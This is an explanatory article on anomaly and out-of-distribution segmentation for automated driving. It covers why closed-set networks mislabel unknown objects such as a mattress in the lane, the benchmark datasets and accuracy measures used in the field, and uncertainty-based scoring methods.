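# Rejecting unknown objects in driving scene segmentation and detection

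## Why driving models mislabel objects they were never trained on

Automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems use neural networks to label what appears in camera images and laser scans of the street. Engineers train these networks on a fixed list of classes, such as road, car, person and traffic sign. Streets also contain objects that are not on the list, such as a mattress that fell from a van, a deer or a length of pipe. Rejecting unknown objects means that the network marks them as present but unknown, instead of mislabelling or missing them. Names for this research include anomaly segmentation, out-of-distribution (OoD) segmentation and open-set recognition.

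The work concerns three kinds of network. A semantic segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel of an image. It outlines the road and each tree, but merges two overlapping cars into one "car" region. An object detection network handles countable things. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025), a survey of street-scene datasets, defines detection as putting a box around each object and assigning the box one of a set of predefined categories. A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses and records a cloud of points where the light bounced back, and a LiDAR segmentation network assigns a class to each point.

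For camera images, the usual list of classes comes from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 cities, most of them German. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, defined 30 classes, chosen partly by how often the objects appear and how much work they take to outline. They then left the rarest classes out of the benchmark, which kept 19. Some objects are therefore missing from the list because they are rare, which also makes them unexpected on the road.

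### How a closed list forces a class

Closed-set prediction means that every output must come from the training list. The last layer of a typical network gives each class a raw score, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With logits z₁ to z_K for K classes, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose a network has only three classes, road, car and person, and a patch of mattress produces the logits 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8, so the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network labels the patch road because that class has the highest probability. No set of logits could have produced "none of these", because the three probabilities always sum to one. Even if the logits were equal, each class would get a probability of one third, and the software would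 still have to pick one.

Suppose a patch of clean asphalt produces the logits 8, 6 and 5. Each is five points higher than for the mattress, but the probabilities are the same because the extra factor of exp(5) cancels. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The 0.84 therefore measures how much better road fits than car or person, not whether road fits at all.

A probability can even rise without any new evidence for its class. If the mattress had scored 3 for road and −1 and −2 for the other two classes, the probability of road would have reached 0.98 only because the other scores fell. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, suggested that this effect helps to explain artificial "fooling" images, which look like nothing in particular but are classified with confidence. A network trained on the ImageNet photo collection also misclassified ordinary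 photographs, labelling a picture of rocks as a baseball and a fish of an untrained kind as a hammerhead shark. Bendale and Boult found that rejecting predictions whose highest probability is low helped somewhat, but they objected that this method rejects uncertain predictions, and only a small fraction of unknown inputs are uncertain for every class.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) supports this with a proof about ReLU networks, a common family whose units pass positive numbers on and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by ever larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region. The gaps between the logits then keep growing,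 and the probability of one class approaches 1. The proof assumes only the mild condition that no two classes have identical linear coefficients in a region. The result concerns inputs scaled far from the training data, which limits how well it applies to driving.

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and an image cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. A photograph of a mattress on a road also consists mostly of familiar asphalt. Still, nothing in this design makes confidence fall as inputs become less familiar. Confidence does fall in radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from stored examples and give all classes nearly equal scores when it is far from every example. For road scenes, the evidence is empirical. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*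 (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reports that closed-set models often make wrong predictions with high confidence when a scene contains objects from outside their training classes.

### A mattress in the lane

The consequences of a wrong output depend on the planner, the software that sets the vehicle's path and speed. Suppose the mattress lies in the vehicle's lane.

The network may label an unknown object as a known class, such as car. In many cases the vehicle will brake anyway, because the planner still receives an obstacle in the right place. But the wrong class can change the manoeuvre or keep the object from triggering a stop. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, the Autoware Foundation's *autoware_obstacle_cruise_planner* receives each obstacle's position, velocity and classification, and plans to stop, slow down or cruise behind it. In the Foundation's related *autoware_motion_velocity_obstacle_stop_module*,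 an object triggers a stop only if its type is on a configurable list and it is close enough to the planned path. A wrong class can also lead to a wrong forecast, so that the vehicle waits for a mattress labelled as a car to pull away.

Labelling the mattress as road is worse, because a vehicle plans its path inside the space marked drivable and would treat the mattress as a surface it can drive over. Failing to recognise real road is a milder mistake, because the vehicle would plan no path there. Lis, Honari and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*, ran a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes over images of real obstacles and treated all pixels labelled road or sidewalk as drivable space. Objects plainly visible in the photographs were marked as drivable. These images are illustrations and give no error rate. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided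 Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) contains a similar picture, in which a closed-set segmentation misses obstacles on the road.

A detector can also fail by drawing no box at all. Detectors label regions without an object as background, and training teaches them to do the same with many things that annotators did not box. A planner that works from the list of detected objects then has nothing to brake for. A missing box does not by itself mean that the lane is free, though, and a segmentation network or a LiDAR sensor may still register something there. LiDAR segmentation can also mislabel the object. The laser pulses bounce off the mattress and produce points, but a closed-set network still gives each point a class from its list, and that class may be road.

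Correct flags can also come too late. According to an older version of the Autoware Foundation's documentation, the stop module cancels a planned stop if stopping in front of the obstacle would require braking harder than a set limit, because the module is not designed for sudden emergency braking. Some other part of the vehicle would then have to react. Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how such flags affect planning in general, and they point out that an animal on the road calls for a different response from lost cargo, which will not move.

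### What counts as unknown

An object is unknown if it fits no class on the network's training list, even if people find it ordinary. A strange-looking object can still be known. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for road images, counts an object as an anomaly only if it fits none of the class definitions in the training data, and explicitly excludes a car in a novel colour. By the same reasoning, an overturned car is still a car. The network may well mislabel it, but unlike the mattress, it has a correct label on the list, which more varied training images could teach the network to use.

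Papers use the term "anomaly" differently. Shoeb and colleagues reserve it for rare instances within the known classes, such as an atypical vehicle, and use "OoD object" for what Chan and colleagues call an anomaly. Under either usage, it can be unclear whether an object belongs to a known class. Chan and colleagues mention vans and rickshaws, which may or may not belong with cars.

Snow, darkness or a foreign road surface can also confuse a network, even when it was trained on every type of object in view. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026), a LiDAR dataset, helps separate this effect from that of unknown objects. It includes one set of streets recorded without unknown objects and another set, recorded at different locations, with them. The paper scores six networks on points of known classes alone, using the average overlap between predicted and true regions. The six networks'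 scores fell by 3.87 to 20.05 percentage points from the first set to the second, with the best network, LIDO, falling from 58.35% to 40.99%. Because the scores leave out points on the unknown objects, mislabelling those objects cannot account for the drop.

Researchers distinguish domain shift, a change in how the scene looks, from semantic shift, the arrival of a new class. It is hard for a rejection method to respond to new classes without responding to every new scene. Lis and colleagues observed that methods based on statistical uncertainty performed worse on unfamiliar road surfaces, where they treated the new texture as an anomaly.

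The void label marks regions that training and scoring ignore. In Cityscapes it covers areas too distant or too hidden to identify, and annotators chose it whenever they were unsure. It also covers clearly visible things that have no class of their own. Cordts and colleagues list animals, luggage, chairs and movable trash bins under a void category named "dynamic". A network may therefore have processed training images with a dog or a suitcase in them and received no correction for whatever it predicted there. Chan and colleagues note that void regions in general are not strictly anomalies, because they occur in the training images. Void also differs from a detector's background, which the detector learns to predict.

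A dataset can use an object's location to decide whether it counts as unknown. Yan and colleagues label an object outside the 19 known classes as an outlier if it lies on the drivable surface or right beside it. Their scoring ignores permanent fixtures away from the road, such as a bench or a trash bin on the far side of a sidewalk, although the same bin would count as an outlier if it were in the lane.

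### Anomaly, obstacle and open-set segmentation

Researchers have turned the problem into three tasks with different outputs. Anomaly segmentation gives every pixel or LiDAR point a score for how likely it is to belong to an unknown object. Obstacle segmentation marks anything on the road surface that cannot be driven over, whether or not its class is known. Huang and colleagues distinguish anomalies by category and obstacles by location, so a tree lying across the road is an obstacle even though it belongs to a known class, vegetation. Open-set segmentation labels the known classes and marks unknown objects in one output. The table shows the correct output of each task in three cases.

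| Task | Mattress in the lane | Person standing in the lane | Deer on the verge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set segmentation | none exists | person | none exists |
| Anomaly segmentation | high score | low score | high score |
| Obstacle segmentation | obstacle | obstacle | outside the task |
| Open-set segmentation | unknown | person | unknown |

Obstacle segmentation comes closest to what a vehicle needs to avoid hitting things, and it doesn't require deciding whether a rickshaw is a car. Chan and colleagues added it to their benchmark partly for that reason. Its weakness is that a deer beside the road doesn't count as an obstacle until it steps onto the road.

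A threshold can turn an anomaly score into an open-set output. Yan and colleagues relabel every point whose score exceeds the threshold as an outlier and let the others keep their closed-set class. But a threshold low enough to catch most unknown objects also turns correctly labelled cars and buildings into outliers, which results on the anomaly task alone do not show. On the same test streets, LIDO's score for known classes fell from 40.99% to 22.98% when the threshold was applied.

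A driving model also needs to reject only part of an image, whereas the older idea of a classifier that declines to answer applies to the whole input. A diagnostic system that is unsure about a scan, for example, can hand the whole case to a doctor. Some driving tests do involve rejecting entire images. Chan and colleagues cite the WildDash benchmark, which includes pictures, such as beach scenes, that don't belong in a road dataset. But in their own road-obstacle images, an obstacle covers on average about 0.1% of the picture. Rejecting the whole image would discard the lane, the kerb and the other traffic, which the vehicle needs to steer around the obstacle or stop behind it.

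A useful rejection therefore marks only the object's region as unknown and leaves the surrounding labels in place. *Neural Network Meta Classifier* (2024), a paper on anomaly segmentation, gives emergency braking as an example of a possible response to an unknown object on the road. Planners can use this "unknown" label. Autoware's stop module, for example, already has a separate setting for objects of type "unknown" that determines how close such an object must be to the vehicle's path before the vehicle stops for it.

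## Choosing test data and accuracy measures

Researchers test rejection methods on images in which the dataset's makers have already decided what is unknown by picking the objects, fixing the list of known classes and marking which pixels count towards the score. These choices can change which method looks better. Chan and colleagues tested three methods that beat a simple softmax baseline on one of their two image sets and lost to it on the other.

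### Lost cargo and pasted objects

*Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the first public datasets of small hazards on the road. The team placed objects such as a pallet, a tyre and a toy car in 13 street settings and filmed them with a stereo camera, producing 2,104 annotated frames with 37 types of obstacle. Annotators outlined the obstacles finely and the free road coarsely, and labelled nothing else. The evaluation excluded objects lower than 5 cm, which the team considered harmless.

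The dataset was built to test a geometric method for detecting anything that stands up from the road surface. For that purpose a child is an obstacle, and *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists humans among the dataset's object categories. The labels became a problem when researchers reused them to test networks trained on Cityscapes, which has a class for people. A network that correctly labels a child as a person is then counted as having missed an anomaly. Chan and colleagues removed the images with children, bicycles or invalid labels, about 13% of the test images.

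In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019), Blum, Sarlin and colleagues also dropped the children and bikes. They relabelled the remaining scenes so that the whole image counts, not only the road, and released 100 images and kept 275 hidden for testing. For a second set, Fishyscapes Static, they pasted cut-out cows, sofas, aeroplanes and other objects into 1,000 Cityscapes images. A third set, Fishyscapes Web, used new objects from the internet every three months, so that nobody could prepare for them.

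Pasting objects into images is easy, but it leaves traces, and a network may react to a hard edge or an odd colour instead of an unfamiliar object. Between March and June 2019, Blum and colleagues improved the blending in Fishyscapes Web. The AP of one method, which compares a network's internal features with those of training images, fell from 61.2% to 30.4%, while the softmax baseline stayed at about 18%. The pasted objects also changed, so blending may not explain the whole drop.

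### Why withheld classes are a weaker test

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) introduced two datasets with their own training images. One of them, StreetHazards, comes from a driving simulator, which renders 250 foreign 3D objects with lighting and shadows that match the scene. Its 1,500 test images show two simulated towns that don't appear in the training images. Researchers can control exactly what a network has seen, but *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* notes that few use StreetHazards because its images look too unlike real ones.

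The other dataset, BDD-Anomaly, uses real photographs from BDD100K, a collection of American driving scenes. It treats motorcycles, trains and bicycles as unknown and excludes every image containing one from the training set. The resulting split has 6,280 training images and 810 test images, and creating it didn't require staging or outlining new objects.

All three anomaly classes in BDD-Anomaly are also in Cityscapes, so the test is valid only for a network retrained on the reduced set. Chan and colleagues declined to use BDD-Anomaly for this reason, and they also found known objects mislabelled as anomalies. The three classes are all common vehicles, which is a narrow sample of unexpected objects. They share wheels, metal surfaces and positions on the road with the cars and buses the network is still trained on, so success on them is poor evidence that a method will detect a mattress or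 a deer. Developers also know the three classes in advance and can tune a method to them.

An object without a class label may still appear in the training images. Sodano, Magistri and colleagues (2024), in *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation*, separated such objects from those absent from the training images in PANIC, a set of about 800 images recorded in Bonn with 58 unknown classes. The 131 public validation images contain things such as garbage bins and parking meters, which appear in the void regions of Cityscapes. The 679 test images, whose labels are hidden, contain things such as forklifts and electric scooters, which do not appear in Cityscapes. The test images are therefore closer to testing a network on objects it has never seen, but they do not guarantee this, because many networks start from weights trained on general photo collections that may well include forklifts.

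### SMIYC, OoDIS and ISSU

SMIYC, the benchmark by Chan and colleagues, has two tracks. The anomaly track has 100 web photographs from around the world, with 26 types of object, such as animals and unusual vehicles, anywhere in the picture. The labelled regions range from 122 to 883,319 pixels. The obstacle track has 327 images from Switzerland and Germany, with staged objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on the road ahead. Its labelled regions range from 18 to 77,435 pixels. Another 85 images show night scenes and extreme weather, but the main results exclude them because they differ greatly from the training images.

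Obstacle segmentation is supposed to cover known classes too, but Chan and colleagues chose only obstacles that also count as anomalies. A high score on this track is therefore no evidence that a method would mark an obstacle from a known class, such as a person lying in the lane.

The SMIYC images are public but the labels are not, so researchers submit their predictions to a server. Blum and colleagues explain that if the test objects are known, a good score could come from either a general method or one trained to spot exactly those objects. Hidden labels reduce this risk, but researchers can still adapt their designs to whatever scores well.

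*OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) outlines every object separately in both SMIYC tracks and the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes. Its 787 test images include the 85 night and bad-weather scenes. The original labels merge touching objects, so a flock of sheep can be one region. Separating them raised the count in the anomaly track from 262 regions to 739 objects.

ISSU, the dataset by Laskar and colleagues, has labels for both the 19 known classes and unknown objects in the same real images, so it can be used to score open-set segmentation. It has 980 still test images and 1,140 annotated video frames from Indian roads, plus a training set from the same country. An object counts as unknown if it fits none of the 19 classes and lies on the road or within about two metres of it. Examples include traffic cones, vendors' goods and deep potholes. Auto-rickshaws are too common there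 to count as unknown, so annotators marked them void. The scoring ignores unknown objects smaller than 7 × 7 pixels.

The table compares the sets, with pixel shares from Chan and colleagues and Laskar and colleagues.

| Dataset | Test images | Source | Unknown pixels | Test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 1,068 | staged objects, Stuttgart area | 0.12% | public |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 | objects pasted into Cityscapes | 2.10% | hidden |
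| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 275 | relabelled Lost and Found | 0.23% | hidden |
| StreetHazards | 1,500 | simulator | 1.00% | public |
| BDD-Anomaly | 810 | American roads | 0.83% | public |
| SMIYC anomaly track | 100 | web photographs | 13.83% | hidden |
| SMIYC obstacle track | 327 | staged objects, Switzerland and Germany | 0.12% | hidden |
| PANIC | 679 | drives in Bonn | – | hidden |
| ISSU, still images | 980 | Indian roads | 2.18% | public |
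| ISSU, video frames | 1,140 | Indian roads, dashcam | 1.20% | public |

Most real drives include long stretches with no unknown object, but several of these sets leave them out. Every image in SMIYC's anomaly track contains an anomaly, and Fishyscapes and PANIC exclude real images without one. Engineers therefore cannot use scores on these sets to estimate how many false alarms to expect in an hour of ordinary driving.

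### Void labels and road-only scoring

Scoring ignores void pixels, so false alarms and missed objects there don't affect the result. The rule has a good reason, since annotators have no agreed answer for these pixels, but it removes some of the hardest cases. In SMIYC's anomaly track, void covers street lights, mountains, water and regions that annotators found ambiguous. In ISSU, it covers the auto-rickshaw, whose class is in doubt.

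The obstacle track treats everything outside the road as void, which leaves about 39% of the average image to score, most of it plain road surface. Blum and colleagues argue that objects differ so clearly in texture from the road that they are easier to tell apart from it than from buildings. Excluding the surroundings also prevents shop fronts, fences and hedges from causing false alarms. On the same ISSU images, the PixOOD method reached an AP of 93.1% when scored only on the road and 20.3% when scored on the whole scene. A small part of such a gap arises because leaving out known pixels raises the share of unknown pixels among the rest.

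Road-only scoring still makes sense for a system that decides when to brake. But it relies on a road outline drawn by annotators, whereas a vehicle must find the road with its own sensors. The score therefore does not reflect mistakes in finding the road.

### Average precision and FPR95

At a given threshold on the anomaly score, let TP be the number of unknown pixels flagged, FN the unknown pixels missed, FP the known pixels flagged and TN the known pixels left alone. Then

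precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN).

A lower threshold flags more pixels, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

AP = ∫ precision d(recall), from recall 0 to recall 1.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95%.

Random scores give an AP equal to the share of evaluated pixels that belong to unknown objects. That share is about 14% on SMIYC's anomaly track and 0.3% on its obstacle track, so an AP of 20% is barely better than chance on the anomaly track but far better on the obstacle track.

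AP can also stay high when a method fails on the hardest objects. If a method gives very low scores to the hardest tenth of unknown pixels, its AP falls by at most about a tenth, but its FPR95 may become very high. On the obstacle track, Chan and colleagues measured an AP of 52.6% and an FPR95 of 47.1% for the road-erasing method of Lis and colleagues. Image resynthesis, which rebuilds the whole picture and compares it with the original, had a lower AP, 37.2%, but an FPR95 of only 4.7%.

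That 4.7% sounds small because FPR95 hides how rare obstacles are. Take an image of two million pixels with the average make-up of the obstacle track:

- 39% is scored road, or 780,000 pixels.
- 0.12% is obstacle, or 2,400 pixels.
- At 95% recall, the network flags 2,280 obstacle pixels.
- At an FPR of 4.7%, it also flags 36,660 road pixels.

Precision is then 2,280 / (2,280 + 36,660), or about 6%, and the other 94% of flagged pixels are road. At an FPR of 0.8%, the best FPR95 in the original SMIYC results for this track, precision would be about 27%. A precision of 88% would require an FPR of 0.04%, or 312 wrongly flagged road pixels.

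Many papers report AUROC, which has the same weakness. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen known one. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, the best method on BDD-Anomaly had an AUROC of 92.6% but an AP of 5.4%. These figures are averages of per-image scores, so they aren't directly comparable with results that pool the pixels of all images.

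All of these measures count pixels, so large objects affect the score more than small ones. Pinggera and colleagues named this bias as the main drawback of their pixel measure. In SMIYC's anomaly track, the largest region has over 7,000 times as many pixels as the smallest, and a method can reach 95% recall while missing many small regions completely. A small region is often a distant object, which the vehicle needs to detect early enough to stop.

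Pixel counts also don't show where the errors are. The 36,660 false pixels in the example could form one large patch across the lane, which might make the car stop, or thousands of specks that a simple filter would remove.

### Counting regions instead of pixels

Chan and colleagues therefore added measures based on components, which are groups of touching pixels with the same label. For a real component k, let P be all the predicted components that overlap it, taken together, and let A be the pixels of all other real components. The adjusted intersection over union is

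sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P| / |(k ∪ P) \ A|,

where the bars count pixels and the backslash means "leaving out". The component counts as found if its sIoU exceeds a threshold τ. Leaving out A means that a prediction covering two neighbouring objects isn't penalised for the pixels on the second one.

False alarms need a separate measure, because a predicted region that touches no real object never enters any sIoU. For a predicted component p, let G be all the real components it overlaps. Its positive predictive value is

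PPV(p) = |p ∩ G| / |p|,

and p counts as a false alarm if this value is τ or less. PPV in turn ignores objects that the method missed. The F1 score combines both kinds of error:

F1(τ) = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP),

where TP, FN and FP now count found components, missed components and false alarms. SMIYC averages F1 over eleven values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75.

Suppose a mattress covers 100 pixels, and a predicted region covers 50 of them plus 10 pixels of road. The sIoU is 50/110, or 0.45, and the PPV is 50/60, or 0.83. The mattress counts as found at τ = 0.25 but missed at τ = 0.5, although most of the predicted region lies on the mattress and a vehicle might brake correctly either way. F1 also weights misses and false alarms equally, though few engineers would do so for an object in the lane.

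The score also depends heavily on clean-up. By default, SMIYC deletes predicted regions smaller than 500 pixels on the anomaly track and 50 on the obstacle track. On the obstacle track, removing this step lowered the best method's average F1 from 54.2% to 30.3%. The smallest obstacle has only 18 pixels, so the filter would delete even a perfect outline of it. The default procedure also uses the test labels to choose the best threshold for classifying pixels, but a vehicle on the road does not have these labels.

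By design, sIoU does not penalize merging, so a single region drawn around several sheep can count as finding all of them. Nekrasov and colleagues use an instance-level AP, which shares only its name and the use of a precision-recall curve with the pixel version. Each predicted object must overlap one real object by a minimum IoU, and the final score is the average over minimums from 50% to 95%. This exposes merged objects, but a predicted region that covers only 40% of a mattress gets no credit.

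### Open-IoU

So far, every known pixel has been just "known". A method could flag the mattress and mislabel the car beside it as road without losing a point. Laskar and colleagues therefore also use open-IoU, a measure from earlier work by Grcić and Šegvić. It starts from the usual overlap score for a known class c,

IoU(c) = TP(c) / (TP(c) + FP(c) + FN(c)),

where TP(c) counts pixels correctly labelled c, FP(c) counts other pixels labelled c, and FN(c) counts pixels of c with a different label. Open-IoU uses the same fraction after the method has applied its "unknown" flags. FP(c) then includes pixels of unknown objects labelled c, and FN(c) includes pixels of c flagged as unknown. The final score is the average over the known classes.

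For example, an image might contain 100,000 car pixels, of which the network labels 90,000 correctly. It also wrongly labels 5,000 pixels of other known classes as car, so the IoU for cars is 90,000/105,000, or 86%. If the rejection step then flags 5,000 of the correct car pixels as unknown but leaves 1,000 pixels of a mattress labeled as car, the open-IoU is 85,000/106,000, or 80%.

Missed unknown objects barely affect this score because they cover few pixels. Laskar and colleagues warn that a method can avoid the drop from IoU to open-IoU by flagging nothing. They report open-IoU at two thresholds, one where the method catches 95% of unknown pixels and one where it wrongly flags 5% of known pixels. They also give the recall at the second threshold.

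## Scoring each pixel by the classifier's uncertainty

The anomaly score that takes the least computation reuses the logits a segmentation network already produces for each pixel. These logits tend to be lower or closer together on unfamiliar objects, so a short formula can turn them into a score without a second network and with almost no extra computing time.

### Four scores from the same logits

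Let z₁ to z_K be a pixel's logits and p₁ to p_K its softmax probabilities. For every score below, a higher value means the pixel is more likely to belong to an unknown object.

Maximum softmax: 1 − max p_k

Entropy: −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K)

Maximum logit: −max z_k

Energy: −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Maximum softmax uses only the top class's probability, while entropy measures how the probability is spread across all classes. Entropy is close to zero when one class has nearly all the probability and reaches log K for K classes, or 1.10 for three, when all are equally likely. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* proposed the maximum logit, and Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed energy in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. Energy is a smoothed maximum logit, and the two are nearly equal when one logit is far above the rest.

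The table gives all four scores for pixels from a network with the classes road, car and person. The last two rows are the mattress and clean asphalt pixels from the earlier softmax example.

| Pixel | Logits | Maximum softmax | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 10, 4, 2 | 0.003 | 0.02 | −10 | −10.00 |
| Uncertain | 2, 1, 1 | 0.42 | 0.98 | −2 | −2.55 |
| Mattress | 3, 1, 0 | 0.16 | 0.52 | −3 | −3.17 |
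| Clean asphalt | 8, 6, 5 | 0.16 | 0.52 | −8 | −8.17 |

All four scores rank the uncertain pixel above the confident one. Only the maximum logit and energy separate the mattress from the asphalt.

### What softmax discards

The mattress and the asphalt get equal probabilities because softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Liu and colleagues show this with an identity:

log(max p_k) = max z_k + energy.

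The right-hand side is 8 − 8.17 for the asphalt and 3 − 3.17 for the mattress. Both equal −0.17, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84. The mattress's lower top logit and higher energy are both signs of an unfamiliar object, but the two changes cancel.

Liu and colleagues found the same effect in a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier gave a top probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, which belongs to none of the ten classes. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. They then tested six sets of unknown images, using a threshold that accepted 95% of the known ones. Replacing maximum softmax with energy reduced the average share of unknown images accepted from 51.0% to 33.0%.

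Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of training images because it raises the logit of the correct class. Training tends to have this effect but doesn't guarantee it. The usual loss also depends only on the differences between logits, so a network could give the mattress the same overall logit level as the asphalt without penalty.

Probabilities are also less reliable when known classes resemble each other. Suppose a distant vehicle could be a bus or a truck, and the network gives both classes a logit of 8 and a third class a logit of 0. The maximum softmax score is then 0.50, higher than for the uncertain pixel in the table, although the vehicle certainly belongs to a known class. The maximum logit score stays at −8. Similar ties cause false alarms along the edges between known objects.

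*Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared the four scores on one network trained on Cityscapes. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95, in per cent. Road Anomaly is a set of 60 web photographs that Chan and colleagues later extended into SMIYC's anomaly track.

| Test set | Maximum softmax | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
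|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 38.2 / 18.6 | 50.7 / 17.0 | 65.5 / 15.6 | 66.4 / 15.7 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, public part | 4.6 / 40.6 | 10.4 / 40.3 | 14.6 / 42.2 | 16.1 / 41.8 |
| Fishyscapes Static, public part | 19.1 / 24.0 | 26.8 / 23.3 | 38.6 / 18.3 | 41.7 / 17.8 |
| Road Anomaly | 15.7 / 71.4 | 17.0 / 71.1 | 19.0 / 70.5 | 19.5 / 70.2 |

The two logit scores have the highest AP on every set. Their FPR95 is clearly better on Fishyscapes Static, but it barely changes on Road Anomaly and is slightly worse on the real Fishyscapes images. The hardest unknown pixels evidently have logits as high as those of many known pixels, which a different formula doesn't fix.

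### Dropout, ensembles and a void class

Other methods measure disagreement between several predictions for the same pixel. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network, normally only during training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training and runs the same image through the network several times. An ensemble uses several networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights.

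In the SMIYC tests, Chan and colleagues scored both methods by mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If one run gives road 0.9 and car 0.1 and another gives the reverse, the averaged prediction is 0.5 for each class, with an entropy of 0.69. Each run alone has an entropy of 0.33, so the score is about 0.37. If both runs give road 0.99, the score is zero, so both methods miss a mattress that every run labels as road with the same confidence.

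A void classifier has one output for each known class and an extra output trained on the void pixels of Cityscapes. The softmax probability of the extra output is the anomaly score.

These are the 2021 SMIYC results, again as AP and FPR95 in per cent.

| Method | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 28.0 / 72.0 | 15.7 / 16.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 28.9 / 69.5 | 3.7 / 50.6 |
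| Ensemble | 17.7 / 91.1 | 1.1 / 77.2 |
| Void classifier | 36.8 / 63.5 | 9.2 / 41.5 |

The ensemble's AP was only slightly above chance on both tracks. On the obstacle track, with the overlap threshold τ at 0.5, the ensemble raised 3,768 false alarms, dropout 2,784, and maximum softmax 1,503. The ensemble and dropout probably raised more because their predictions also disagree about unfamiliar road surfaces, the weakness that Lis and colleagues observed in uncertainty methods.

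The void classifier raised only 350 false alarms but missed 365 of the 388 obstacles. The void regions it learned from probably have little in common with a stuffed toy or a tree stump lying on asphalt.

But the comparison is unfair to dropout and the void classifier, because both ran on an older network than maximum softmax did. The older network's mean IoU over the known classes was 80.3% on Cityscapes, against 90.3% for the newer one. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020) ran dropout on the newer design in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*. Dropout's AP on Lost and Found was 55%, compared with 27% for maximum softmax and 46% for plain entropy. On pasted Fishyscapes objects, it reached 26%, against 28% for entropy. So the SMIYC figures partly reflect the weaker network, but dropout had no consistent advantage on the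 better one.

Its cost is harder to excuse. Dropout took 19.7 seconds per image on the benchmark's graphics card, compared with 1.2 seconds for maximum softmax.

### Entropy maximisation

All the scores so far, except the void classifier's, depend on behaviour that the network was never trained to have. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) proposed training this behaviour directly with an auxiliary set of outliers. The set cannot include everything a vehicle might meet, but a network that learns to respond to some unknown objects may also respond to others. The paper reported better detection of outliers unlike those used in training, for both images and text.

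Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk adapted the idea to driving scenes. They started with a network already trained on Cityscapes and took their outliers from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They removed small images and any that contained a Cityscapes class, such as a person or a car, which left 46,751. In each pass through the training data, they mixed 297 randomly chosen COCO images with all 2,975 Cityscapes training images. They kept the COCO photographs as separate images rather than pasting objects from them into street scenes.

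The two sources have different losses, the quantities that training tries to reduce. For a Cityscapes pixel with correct class y, the loss is the usual one:

ℓ_in = −log p_y.

A COCO pixel has no correct class, so its loss averages over all K classes:

ℓ_out = −(log p₁ + … + log p_K) / K.

This second loss is smallest when every class has probability 1/K, which is also where entropy is highest. With the mattress probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, it is 1.84, and with three equal probabilities it falls to 1.10. The total is

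L = (1 − λ) × average ℓ_in + λ × average ℓ_out,

where λ sets the balance. The team used λ = 0.9 and trained for four passes. At test time, the score is simply the entropy, so the retrained network runs as fast as the original.

On Lost and Found, retraining raised the AP of the entropy score from 46% to 76% and lowered its FPR95 from 35% to 9%. On the public Fishyscapes images with pasted objects, AP rose from 28% to 81%. Both versions use the same network design and score, so the gain comes from the extra training.

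Retraining hardly reduced this network's accuracy on known classes, with mean IoU on Cityscapes falling from 90% to 89%. A weaker network, DualGCN, lost more accuracy and improved less at detecting unknown objects. Its mean IoU fell from 80% to 76%, while its AP on Lost and Found rose from 36% to 51%. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk also measured how removing known-class labels from high-entropy pixels affects mean IoU. With entropy scaled to a maximum of 1, thresholds of 0.3 or more changed the stronger network's mean IoU by less than one percentage point. At 0.2, the retrained version lost three points and the original lost five. These mean IoU figures come from Cityscapes itself, so they don't show how much accuracy would fall on unfamiliar streets.

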